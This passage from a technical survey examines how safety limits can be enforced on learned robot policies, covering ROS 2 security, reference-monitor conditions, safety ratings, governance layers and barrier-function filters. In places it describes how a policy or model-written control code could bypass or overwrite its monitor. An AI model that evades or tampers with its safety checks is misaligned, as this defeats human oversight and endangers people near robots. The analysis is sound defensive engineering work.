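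People who had never tried ROS 2 mostly saw no urgency in changing. Those who had tried it and gone back to ROS 1 were more likely to depend on ROS 1 packages that nobody had converted. Of the 30 respondents who described difficulties migrating their own packages, 27 had needed other packages that did not yet exist for ROS 2. No respondent with a purely industrial background was waiting for ROS 1 support to end, which fits the small effect that the end of support later had on downloads.

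The sample was small, about half the respondents had used ROS only for academic projects, and more than a fifth were in Portugal, where Castilho was studying. Companies with robots in public places might care more about security. Still, the answers suggest that people change their middleware to get capabilities they need but wait when the change would break something they rely on. A safety control that came with ROS 2 could have reached these users without anyone first having to persuade them that they needed it.

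### How often owners switch security on

The security extension for ROS 1, SROS, never became part of the standard version. Fazzari, in *What is SROS 2* (2019), describes it as essentially a fork, a separate copy of the code that its developers had to maintain alongside the original. By 2022, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that none of the early efforts to secure ROS 1 was still actively maintained.

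SROS2 avoids this problem because ROS 2 already includes its features. According to the ROS 2 documentation, though, they stay off until somebody enables them, even when all the key and permission files are in place.

No one seems to have published a count of how many ROS 2 robots run with SROS2 enabled. In an August 2026 post on the ROS forum, *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?*, a security engineer asked whether operators of autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) watch for attacks or set up SROS2 once and leave it. The only reply did not answer, but invited the engineer to join ROS security work that the Open Source Robotics Alliance, which oversees ROS, was about to start.

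The closest thing to a measurement is a 2019 survey by Alias Robotics and the research institute Joanneum Research, which had 43 responses when they published the first results. Of the respondents, 53 per cent protected their robots with measures at the edge of the network, such as firewalls, and 36 per cent used measures on each robot. The second figure would include any protection on the robot, not only SROS2, so the share using SROS2 was probably lower. While 73 per cent thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, only 26 per cent had invested anything that year.

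This survey is old, and people who answer a questionnaire about robot security probably care more about the subject than most robot owners do. More recently, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes a gap between the security that robot software supports and what operators have deployed, with many ROS 2 systems only partly configured. That is consistent with low use of SROS2, but the paper does not give a usage rate.

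### What SROS2 costs in effort and speed

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues blame the gap between interest and investment partly on tools that are hard to use, and their own trial of SROS2 shows how much work remains. SROS2 needs six files for each process, or group of processes, with its own security identity. A command can generate these files by checking which nodes are using which topics on a running robot, but it records only what is happening at that moment. If a node makes a brief service request a minute later, the permission for it will be missing.

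Developers therefore have to switch access control on, restart the robot's software, look for refused messages, add the missing permissions and try again. If node or topic names change when a robot joins a fleet, they may need wildcards, which make the rules easier to maintain but looser. At the time of the trial, SROS2 had no special tool for delivering the files to robots, and renewing keys and certificates was still a weak point. Respondents to the 2019 survey nevertheless found security easier to set up in ROS 2 than in ROS 1, rating the difficulty at 5 out of 10 compared with 6.6.

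Security also slows messages down. In *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018) sent messages of 16 to 12,000 bytes between two computers, over a cable and over Wi-Fi. In some cases SROS2 almost doubled the delay, and it cut the amount of data the link could carry by almost half. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between the machines, reduced performance less, but it depends on a central server and does not control which topics each node may use.

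Kim and colleagues tested the first ROS 2 release on virtual machines, so their figures may no longer apply. Al-Batati, Koubaa and colleagues (2026), in *ROS 2 in a Nutshell*, put the delay from SROS2 at 0.5 to 2 milliseconds per hop. In a delivery robot, an image might travel from the camera to the policy, and the resulting command from the policy to a monitor and then to the wheel controller. Those three hops would add 1.5 to 6 milliseconds. This would hardly matter for a policy that produces an output every 200 milliseconds. At 1,000 commands a second, the delay from a single hop could exceed the 1-millisecond interval between commands. Large camera images might be delayed longer than average, because Kim and colleagues found that encryption delay grew with message size.

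One way to save time is to secure only the traffic that leaves the robot. A developer named Tomoya suggested this in the forum thread *Expose secure communication only with specified entities*, for robots that must communicate with other companies' devices. This is a reasonable defense against outsiders on the network, but a learned policy's commands to the wheels usually stay inside the robot. Without access rules on that internal traffic, the policy could bypass its monitor.

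### Policies that reach the motors without ROS

A control in ROS also depends on the policy's commands passing through ROS. Some policies do use it, but many developers run theirs with separate toolkits from machine-learning research. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, describes how three of these handle a model's outputs:

- The deployment script for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, sent the model's raw outputs to the motors without checking that they were within bounds.
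- π0 (also written pi0), a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, streamed its actions over a WebSocket, a two-way network connection, without validation.
- LeRobot, an open-source toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face, includes a component that checks bounds, but Gupta calls it "easy to omit".

A system can use ROS and still lack a check. The program that receives π0's actions could publish them on a ROS topic, where a monitor could inspect them. LeRobot can bypass ROS more completely. Trossen Robotics' *Aloha* guide includes a configuration file for Aloha, a low-cost robot with two arms, that has LeRobot address the motors directly through a serial port. ROS permissions and recordings do not cover that link, so any limit would have to be in LeRobot, in the operating system's control of the port or in the motors.

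These are mostly research tools, and a company may add its own checks before selling a robot. It is harder to tell what humanoid makers do when they write their control software in-house, because there seems to be no public comparison of how their policies' commands reach the motors. The list of 1,579 companies does not help, because a company can use ROS for simulation or mapping and still run the motors with something else. The share of learned policies that a safety control in ROS could reach is therefore unknown, and may be well below the share of robots that run ROS.

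### Whether to make a control the default

Users who moved to ROS 2 got DDS automatically, but each of them has to decide to use SROS2 and do extra work to set it up. This suggests that a safety control should be on by default. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody knows how many users have enabled SROS2, and a feature that users rank as a low priority might spread slowly anyway.

The setting for the range of node discovery is much simpler and gives clearer evidence. A user can restrict discovery from the whole local network to one machine by setting a single variable. In the forum thread *Proposal : Restrict DDS to localhost by default*, one user described an organisation that tells its developers to do this. Although it takes only a moment, somebody forgets a couple of times a year, and the extra traffic slows the wired network and brings down the Wi-Fi.

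ROS developers tried to make the restriction the default in the 2023 Iron release, but gave up because some of their tests failed with it. Users also objected in the thread *Unconfigured DDS considered harmful to Networks* that robots with several computers would no longer work without extra configuration. The developers write in their notes on *Function rcl_get_automatic_discovery_range* that they intend to change the default in a future version. According to the documentation's *Improved Dynamic Discovery* page, the default range is still the whole local network.

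People may remove a safer default if it gets in their way. An early LeRobot configuration file for Aloha, of which D-Robotics hosts a copy, allowed each motor to turn by at most 5 degrees per command. According to a comment in the file, users could raise or remove the limit once they felt more confident. The version in Trossen's Aloha guide has the same comment, which gives 5 degrees as the default, but the setting below it is "null", which means no limit. For other arms, Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation* guide has users apply the 5-degree limit the first time they control the robot by hand. It warns that the motion may be less smooth, then gives the command for removing the limit.

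These instructions make removing the limit seem normal, but they do not show how many people ran a policy without it. The developer edition of Unitree's Go2 may reflect a similar preference for convenience. Frequent false alarms could also lead operators to disable a safety monitor. A legal duty to keep a control on might make owners accept more inconvenience.

Limiting a policy's actions need not cause much inconvenience. Gupta built a checker that clips any action outside set bounds and tested it in simulation with three learned policies. It took about 13 microseconds per call, far less than the delay from SROS2. The policies completed 251 of 450 attempts with the checker and 260 of 450 without it. Success fell slightly for all three, but no difference was statistically significant. The largest drop, from 31 to 28 successes out of 50, came from the smallest test, which could not rule out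 a real loss.

Gupta calculated these limits from demonstrations of each task. A commonly used, hand-picked limit would have clipped a significant fraction of the experts' movements. A default limit in shared software would have a similar problem, because no single number suits both a warehouse vehicle and a small robot arm. The middleware could refuse to pass on a policy's commands until a developer has declared limits, but many developers would then probably enter very large numbers to get their robots moving. It would be less of an obstacle if the middleware proposed limits based on recordings of normal operation. Developers also need a way to relax one limit without losing the others. SROS2's main switch turns authentication, access control and encryption on or off together, so a developer who turns it off to solve one problem loses all three.

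A well-chosen default would still take years to reach most robots, because many users stay on one ROS 2 release for a long time. Humble, released in 2022, made up 32.8 per cent of ROS downloads in October 2023, 39.4 per cent a year later and 48.5 per cent in the 2025 report. The newer Jazzy release made up 24.5 per cent in that report. A control that first appeared in a later release would not reach robots running either one. Maintainers could add it to the older releases as an update, but robots that had worked for years might then start refusing commands.

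## What a software layer needs in order to enforce a rule on a robot

A limit that is on by default protects people only if a learned policy cannot exceed it. Much robot software stores limits or reports when they are exceeded, but does not stop the commands from reaching the motors.

### Declaring, detecting, advising and enforcing

A developer declares a limit by writing it where software can read it, such as a top speed of 1.5 metres per second in a configuration file. Software detects a breach by comparing the robot's commands or movements with the limit, and it advises an operator by reporting the result so that the operator can act on it. Software enforces the limit by stopping or changing a forbidden command before the motors carry it out, even if the policy repeats the command and no person reacts.

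*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in which enforcement saved an aircraft after advice had failed. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A recorded voice called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times, but the pilot could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

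Monitoring alone cannot enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it before a forbidden step, but cannot predict what it will do next. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides the actions a monitor sees into controllable actions, which it can prevent, and actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach occurs at a controllable action and a computer can always determine whether the next action would be a breach.

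One of their examples forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking the login. Another requires the system to deliver something within three time units of a request. The breach occurs when the clock ticks past the limit, and the monitor can't stop the clock, so it can only record the breach.

A gate that can only block messages to the wheels can enforce "no drive commands for two seconds after the bumper touches something". It cannot enforce "the wheels must stop within half a second of a stop request", because the wheels may keep turning at the last speed they received. That rule needs a component that can brake the wheels itself.

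Even a perfectly enforced rule covers only what the robot's software does. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, states that a safeguard's rule governs which actions the system may take and does not guarantee that the world stays in a safe state. For example, a gate that limits every speed command can't keep a person from stepping in front of the robot.

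### Conditions for enforcement

The classic conditions for an enforcement mechanism come from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to run their own programs on one shared computer, and Anderson assumed that some of them would be hostile. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against what its user may do. The hardware and software that carry out these checks must meet three conditions:

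- **Always invoked.** The check applies to every program, including the operating system itself.
- **Tamper-proof.** If a program or a person can alter the mechanism, nobody can rely on its decisions.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it thoroughly enough to show that it is complete and correct.

Anderson judged that operating systems of 100,000 instructions or more were virtually impossible to validate, and ROS 2 is larger than that. He proposed putting the security functions into a small kernel. A safety check in the middleware would likewise have to be a small part that engineers can examine separately.

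The conditions now apply beyond computer security. NIST's *general reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, extends them to any mechanism that enforces a constraint, and cites a book on safety engineering as well as Anderson's report. But they remain optional. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the corresponding NIST security control, the control is not in any of NIST's baselines, including those for industrial equipment. A baseline is the standard set of controls for systems at a given level of risk.

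On a moving machine, the decision must also come early enough to change the outcome. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller set in which the controller can also keep satisfying it. An enforcement mechanism has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

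For a robot approaching an obstacle, the distance it needs is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is its speed, τ the delay between seeing the obstacle and braking, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works this out for a warehouse robot at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. It needs 0.95 metres. If the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres of free space, a gate should refuse the command to continue. Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 12 centimetres, including any delay that the check itself causes.

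A moving machine also needs a safe state to fall back to. Schneider's monitor ends the offending program, which is usually harmless on an office computer, but an aircraft cannot simply stop, and a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A layer that could only block actions, following a simple rule against hot objects near children, would freeze the robot while it holds the pan and leave the danger in place. The paper proposes that the robot instead slow down, keep 1 metre away rather than the usual 0.3, and put the pan down farther away.

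### Four situations that test the conditions

A policy that sends commands directly to the motor driver bypasses any check in ROS. Some machine-learning toolkits already work this way. The operating system can prevent this if the policy runs under a user account that can't access the motor's port, and only a driver program containing the safety limit can. The operating system and the driver then enforce the limit, and ROS only carries messages to them.

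**A monitor in the same process as the policy** shares its memory. A fault in the policy's code, or in any library it loads, can overwrite the monitor's limits, and a crash ends both. Anyone verifying the monitor also has to consider everything else in the process, which is too much code to verify. Running the monitor in a separate process solves much of this, but it also needs its own user account, because operating systems normally let a program end others that run under the same account.

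How much tampering to expect depends on the policy. A model that only outputs speeds cannot rewrite its monitor, so the danger comes from bugs and malicious packages. But in Code as Policies, a research system from Google, a language model writes control code that the robot runs. If that code runs without restrictions, the model has much the same opportunities as the hostile programmer Anderson had in mind.

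An intruder with full rights on the main computer can alter every control stored there, as with the flaw in Unitree's Go2. Only controls on separate hardware meet the tamper-proof condition, and only if the main computer can't change them. If the main computer can install new firmware on the motor controller or raise its speed limit, an intruder there can too.

**A closed motion controller below ROS** runs software that only the manufacturer can change. ROS programs might send it a walking speed, from which it calculates the movement of each joint. A check in ROS can limit the requested speed but can't control the joint forces, and it misses any commands that the manufacturer's remote control sends directly to the controller. Limits inside the controller apply to the speed, the joint forces and the remote control's commands. The controller can also react quickly and keep the robot balanced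 while it stops. It is a much better place than ROS to enforce a rule, but it has the serious drawback that buyers can't inspect it. They have to rely on the manufacturer's word or on an independent assessment.

### Functional-safety ratings

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system doing its job. The general international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), and the machinery standard ISO 13849 defines performance levels (PL) from a to e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour:

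| Level in IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable level in ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b and c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

A dangerous failure is a fault that would keep the safety function from working when needed, such as a stop circuit that would not cut the power. It leads to an accident only if the need arises before anyone notices the fault. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulates 4 million hours a year. Its owner should expect about four dangerous failures a year at the weak end of SIL 2, and about one every two and a half years at the strong end. For the most serious failures in commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues cite a stricter threshold of one per billion flight hours.

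These failure rates are too low to measure just by running a robot and waiting. If no failure occurs in n hours, the rate is below about 3/n per hour, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour would therefore take 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a single robot. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from data on the components. Software does not wear out, so the standards prescribe how to specify, write, review and test it. A software rating is therefore mainly evidence of how carefully its developers worked.

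Standard ROS 2 has no safety rating. An assessor needs a fixed version with a defined safety function, written requirements, tests that trace back to them, and a known operating system and processor underneath. ROS 2 is a general toolkit with many corporate and volunteer contributors, a new release every year, and interchangeable messaging systems. It usually runs on an ordinary version of Linux that has no safety rating either. A manufacturer therefore cannot point to ROS 2 as the part that guarantees a stop, although this does not show that ROS 2 is unreliable.

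Some companies sell certified derivatives of ROS 2. Apex.AI reworked it for vehicles as Apex.OS, later renamed Apex.Grace. In 2021 the German inspection company TÜV NORD certified Apex.OS to ASIL D, the highest of the four levels in the car industry's standard ISO 26262. TÜV NORD certified it as a "safety element out of context", which means that assessors examined it against assumed uses and a vehicle maker has to show that those assumptions hold in its vehicle.

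The certificate covers the framework that runs programs and carries their messages, but not the customer's own programs, including any learned policy, or the limits chosen for that policy. Robots that run the free version do not benefit from the certificate. ASIL D also sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour, which software alone cannot meet. A certified framework would be a sounder base for a safety monitor than standard ROS 2, but the monitor would still need its own assessment.

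### The case for the middleware, premise by premise

In their June 2026 harness paper, Lee and colleagues give the most detailed argument for enforcement in ordinary ROS 2. They start with what a learned policy does to a robot, then work out which layer can respond and what that layer should contain.

Lee and colleagues begin with the premise that a learned policy disturbs control, computing and communication at once. The claim about communication is weakest for a policy that runs on the robot itself. ROS's basic velocity message contains six numbers and takes up 48 bytes, while their sample configuration allows 4,096. The network matters more when the policy runs on a remote server and the robot has to send it images. Conventional programs can also have unpredictable running times, so the need to control computing time is not unique to learned models.

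Next they claim that only the middleware reaches all three. They compare what each layer can both observe and control:

| Layer | Control | Computing | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot application | directly | indirectly | not at all |
| Middleware | through its own settings | through its own settings | through its own settings |
| Network | not at all | not at all | directly |
| Processor scheduling | not at all | directly | not at all |

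As the middleware row shows, middleware is an appealing place to enforce rules because it has some access to everything, but the main difficulty is that it relies on other layers for control. It depends on the operating system's scheduler to limit a policy's computing time and on the network to deliver a command on time. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that the middleware should combine the work of the other layers without replacing it. But events in layers the middleware cannot observe can defeat its rules, so by Anderson's standard it is neither always invoked nor tamper-proof.

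The comparison also depends on how it divides the layers. It treats the network and processor scheduling as separate layers, but on most robots a single operating system manages both and decides which programs may open the motor's port. The operating system doesn't interpret the messages, however, so it handles a velocity command only as a string of bytes. An operating system combined with a small program that interprets commands might cover as much as the middleware does, and would be harder to bypass.

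From these premises Lee and colleagues conclude that the middleware should host three functions, which they call Projection, Isolation and Transfer.

Projection checks each command when the policy publishes it. The command must lie within the declared range, be recent enough, and fit the current load on the processor and the network. If it fails, the middleware drops it or substitutes the last command that passed. Substitution is risky on a moving robot because repeating an approved speed of 1.5 metres per second for one second carries the robot another 1.5 metres, perhaps towards the obstacle that prompted the new command. A check in the program that receives the commands and drives the wheels would cover every sender, and other code in the policy's process could not reach it.

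Isolation reserves processor time and network capacity for the policy. The developer declares how often the policy produces an output, how large the messages are and how long a calculation can take, and the middleware accepts the reservation only if it fits within the available capacity alongside the others. At the sample configuration's 8 milliseconds per calculation and 100 outputs a second, the policy could occupy its processor 80 per cent of the time. A second model that needed 3 milliseconds in every 10 would have to run on another processor. Because inference time varies with the input, the declared maximum would be an estimate from measurements, and the calculation for an unusual scene could take longer.

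Transfer hands control to a verified fallback controller when the policy leaves the conditions it can handle. In the sample configuration, this happens when a score published by the policy itself rises above 0.7, so the safeguard depends on the policy it guards. The score is supposed to rise when a scene differs from the policy's training data, but Kim and colleagues note in the guardrails paper that vision-language-action models estimate their own uncertainty poorly. A policy that is wrong but confident would stay in control unless one of the other checks caught it. Lee and colleagues want positive evidence that the policy is working within its limits again before it gets control back, but they don't specify how much.

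The scheme is voluntary. A node without a declared profile behaves as before, which would let developers adopt the scheme one model at a time. But a developer can also avoid the checks by not writing a profile, and few users seem to have enabled SROS2, which is similarly optional. To meet the always-invoked condition, the wheel controller would have to refuse commands from any node without a profile.

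### A safe command that arrives too late

The late steering command in the harness paper is still the best argument for combining the checks, because no single check would catch it. The arithmetic is easier with a braking example. Suppose Or's warehouse robot is travelling at 1.2 metres per second when its camera records an obstacle 1 metre ahead, and the policy correctly decides to brake.

If the brakes act after 0.25 seconds, the robot rolls 0.30 metres, travels another 0.45 metres while braking, and stops 25 centimetres short of an obstacle 1 metre away. If the calculation overruns by 0.3 seconds, the robot rolls 0.66 metres before it starts to brake, needs 1.11 metres to stop, and hits the obstacle. The command is identical in both cases, so it passes a check of its content both times.

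A gate that rejected the late command on arrival would make matters worse, because the robot would not brake at all. The fallback has to take over as soon as the time budget runs out, without waiting for a command to check. Lee and colleagues provide for this by letting an overrun trigger Transfer. Basin and colleagues found the same limit for rules with deadlines, which a mechanism cannot enforce by blocking alone. It also needs its own clock and its own way to act.

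Many wheel controllers have a timeout that would catch much of this without the middleware. The timeout would miss a command that arrives on schedule but is based on an old image, unless the message also includes the time of that image. ROS's basic velocity message has no time field, though a timestamped version exists. The example therefore supports better timestamps and a controller timeout at least as strongly as it supports a new middleware layer.

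Lee and colleagues have built none of this, so no one has measured how well the parts work together. They cite encouraging results for single parts. An existing ROS 2 add-on that allocates access to graphics processors and similar chips cut delays in safety-critical chains of tasks by up to 91 per cent, and the software of an autonomous racing car checks a learned output every cycle. The most striking result they cite is a tenfold change in reliability when developers altered only the software around a model, but it comes from language-model agents doing software tasks. They propose the equivalent experiment for robots, which would keep one policy fixed, vary the software around it and measure the effect on safety.

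### A separate governance layer, tested in simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) places the control above ROS 2. A planning model can command the robot only by requesting a packaged skill, such as grasping an object. Each package declares the skill's preconditions, the permissions it needs, its risk level and how to undo it. A governance layer checks whether the robot may use the skill and then whether the specific request is acceptable. It can allow the request, modify it (for example by lowering the speed), deny it or refer it to a person. While the skill runs, a monitor looks for violations, and a recovery component can pause the robot or return it to an earlier safe state.

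The test used a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, with 1,000 trials for each method and task. Half the trials included an attempt at something the rules forbade. The others introduced a problem during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming close. The comparison systems included fixed rules and imitations of two published safeguards, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which both check a plan only before it starts.

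| Measure | Fixed rules | AutoRT and RoboGuard imitations | Governance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions intercepted | 59.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during execution | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which unsafe execution continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |

A gate can work as designed and still let harmful requests through. In one set of 1,000 interception trials, the layer blocked 490 forbidden requests and allowed 17. Those 17 went through the checks and passed because the rules did not fully account for context, for example when a skill was acceptable in one setting but forbidden in another. The layer rejected no legitimate requests, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and expect false rejections on real robots.

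The 61.3 per cent detection rate is little guide to how well a real watcher would detect danger. The simulation decided by chance whether the watcher noticed each violation, using a probability that Qin and colleagues had set for each type of environment. Those probabilities averaged 60 per cent, so the result largely reproduces the input. With the probability set to 0 the watcher detected nothing, and with it set to 1 it detected 96.4 per cent. The lowest rate, 24.8 per cent for people near the robot, also needs careful interpretation, because the proximity check was active only in the environment meant for sharing with people, one of four that the trials drew equally often. The difference between some monitoring and none is more informative, because a system that checks only the plan cannot react to a person who arrives later.

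Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks, assuming that the robot's software accepts commands only from the governance layer. Standard ROS 2 doesn't meet that assumption until someone sets up access rules to enforce it. The proof therefore leaves the hard part, preventing commands from bypassing the layer, to the engineers who install it.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for this type of control. The checks before execution took about half a microsecond in the simulation, and Qin and colleagues estimate that ROS 2 messaging would add 100 to 500 microseconds per request. That delay is acceptable for a decision to start grasping something. The design does not suit a VLA that outputs a continuous stream of movements, because there are no separate skill requests to approve. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism and argue that a check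 at the point of publishing would cover both kinds of model. If the governance layer crashes, all actions halt by default, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong when the robot needs to act quickly.

### Modular guardrails

The hot-pan example appears in a position paper by Kim and colleagues for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's central claim is that no single safeguard can cover every kind of danger. A filter on physical movement cannot recognise that handing someone a knife may be inappropriate, and a language model that can recognise this is too slow to prevent a collision. The paper therefore argues for dividing the work among safeguards, but it does not commit to a particular layer of robot software.

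They propose a decision gate, which reviews plans before the robot begins, and an action gate, which limits the motor commands during execution. Every plan and command must pass through these gates, and engineers must be able to test and replace each part separately. They agree that training the policy to be safe improves its usual behaviour, but point out that this alone leaves nothing between the policy and the motors when the policy meets a situation unlike its training. They also argue against relying on a single external safeguard, because it covers only the type of danger its designers had in mind.

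The argument for an external barrier is sound and follows almost directly from Anderson's conditions. Kim and colleagues go further than their evidence when they claim that this architecture is necessary. They illustrate it with imagined deployments and report no experiment comparing it with a simpler arrangement. A speed limit and a stop circuit might be enough for a slow robot in a fenced area.

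The paper also acknowledges that its decision gate might make the same mistakes as the policy it is meant to check. The gate would often be a large model itself, and large models from different companies can share training data and methods, so both might misjudge the same scene in the same way. A fixed limit on speed or force doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the scene.

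A large model in the decision gate would also take time to answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate should apply cautious limits, such as a lower speed, until the answer arrives. The decision gate's slow review of plans could then run in the middleware, which has access to the camera images, the instruction and the proposed goal. The action gate's fast limits could go into a motion controller that the policy cannot change, where they would remain in force if the middleware failed.

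## Safety monitors for learned policies

A gate in front of the motors needs a rule for deciding which commands to pass. The simplest rule compares each command with fixed limits. A safety filter adjusts each command based on the robot's surroundings, while the Simplex design transfers control from the policy to a simpler controller. Researchers have also built monitors to predict when a policy is about to fail. Fixed limits are the easiest of these to share among robots, and failure predictors are the hardest.

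### Checking the range and age of each command

SafeContract, the checker that Gupta tested in simulation, shows how a range check works. A developer sets a lower and an upper bound for each joint, and a limit on how far a command may differ from the previous one. The checker clips any value outside its bounds, limits the change from the previous command, and then clips again, because limiting the change can push a value back out of bounds. It also logs the time, joint and size of every breach.

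SafeContract sets its bounds from recorded demonstrations, with a target of covering 95 per cent of normal behaviour. In Gupta's tests, the bounds covered 97.9 per cent of the demonstrations held back for checking and were 25 per cent tighter than bounds set at four standard deviations, a common rule of thumb.

Clipping only part of a command can change the robot's path. A wheeled robot with forward speed v and turning rate ω follows a curve of radius v/ω. If the policy requests 2 metres per second and 1 radian per second, the radius is 2 metres. If a check lowers the speed to 1.5 metres per second but leaves the turning rate unchanged, the radius shrinks to 1.5 metres, and the robot may cut a corner that the policy meant to avoid. Reducing both values by a quarter keeps the robot on the original curve.

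A freshness check measures the age of the camera image on which a command is based. The right maximum age depends on how the policy produces its actions. The robot arm in Agarwal (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, runs π0.5, a newer version of the π0 model. Each calculation takes about 0.18 seconds and produces ten actions, which the arm carries out at 20 a second. The image is about 0.18 seconds old when the arm starts the first action and about 0.63 seconds old when it starts the tenth. A maximum age of 0.2 seconds would reject nine of the ten actions.

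Range and freshness checks take very little time and work with any policy whose commands have known units. But they don't take the surroundings into account, so a range check that allows a speed of 1 metre per second in an empty corridor also allows it in front of a person.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter based on a control barrier function takes the surroundings into account. The function, h, is a number that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter requires that

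dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The robot may approach the edge, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the general form, in which a suitable function of h can replace a·h. If the robot starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition, it stays safe.

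For a robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance to the obstacle and dmin the smallest distance allowed. Then h = d − dmin, and driving at speed v reduces h at the rate v. The condition becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ a(d − dmin).

With a = 1 per second, d = 1.2 metres and dmin = 0.4 metres, the limit is 0.8 metres per second. The filter reduces a policy output of 1.5 metres per second to 0.8, the nearest permitted speed, and leaves an output of 0.5 unchanged.

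The limit falls as the robot advances. If the policy's output stays above the limit, the distance left before dmin shrinks from 0.8 metres to 0.29 metres after one second and 0.04 metres after three, but never reaches zero.

This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A filter that had been running all along would have begun slowing the robot from 1.5 metres per second when it was 1.9 metres away. The robot would have needed to brake at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared, just under the limit of 1.6 that Or assumes for a warehouse robot.

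An approaching obstacle makes the limit stricter. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second from the same 1.2 metres, the limit becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 metres per second, so the robot has to back away. The filter needs the person's speed as well as their position to calculate this.

A robot arm needs a condition of this kind for each part that might hit something. A small optimisation program then finds the motion that satisfies all these conditions while staying as close as possible to the policy's output. With five guarded parts, Agarwal's filter finished within 2.2 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases.

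### When the distance is wrong

Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too far. The filter still receives 1.2 metres and allows 0.8 metres per second, but the true distance is 0.9 metres and the limit should have been 0.5 metres per second. If the error persists, the robot stops about 0.1 metres from the obstacle when it should have stayed 0.4 metres away. With an error of more than 0.4 metres, it would hit the obstacle, even though the filter solved its equation correctly at every step.

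The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the robot's perception is. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres can add 0.3 metres to dmin. This keeps the robot safe, but when the reading is accurate, the robot stops 0.7 metres from everything, which could make a narrow aisle impassable. Learned object detectors rarely come with a firm maximum error, and they can miss an object altogether.

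Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a filter called AEGIS to π0.5 and tested it on robot arms. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the camera image, and the filter keeps the robot's hand outside an ellipsoid drawn around it. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the system picks the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it.

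In 1,600 simulated attempts, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues trace the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. Parts of the arm that the filter did not guard also hit things occasionally. On a physical Franka arm, π0.5 hit the obstacles without AEGIS and avoided them with it, but Hu and colleagues show these trials on video and give no counts.

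Agarwal built on AEGIS by guarding the wrist and forearm as well and tracking obstacles that move. One simulated test, in which the obstacle slides 30 centimetres, separates the sources of error:

| What the filter used | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Obstacle position from the start of the attempt | 30.3% |
| Camera estimate, updated by tracking | 22.4% |
| Camera estimate of shape, true motion | 20.2% |
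| Exact shape and true motion | 18.4% |

(The second row used a slightly different prompt to find the obstacle.) So perfect perception would have prevented only a few more collisions than the working system did. Most of the remaining collisions must have other causes, such as the unguarded elbow and upper arm, or the approximate model that predicts how the forearm moves. A guarantee also depends on that model, on which parts of the arm the filter guards, and on how often the filter runs. Agarwal counts any disturbance of more than 1 millimetre as a collision, which means many of the collisions were light.

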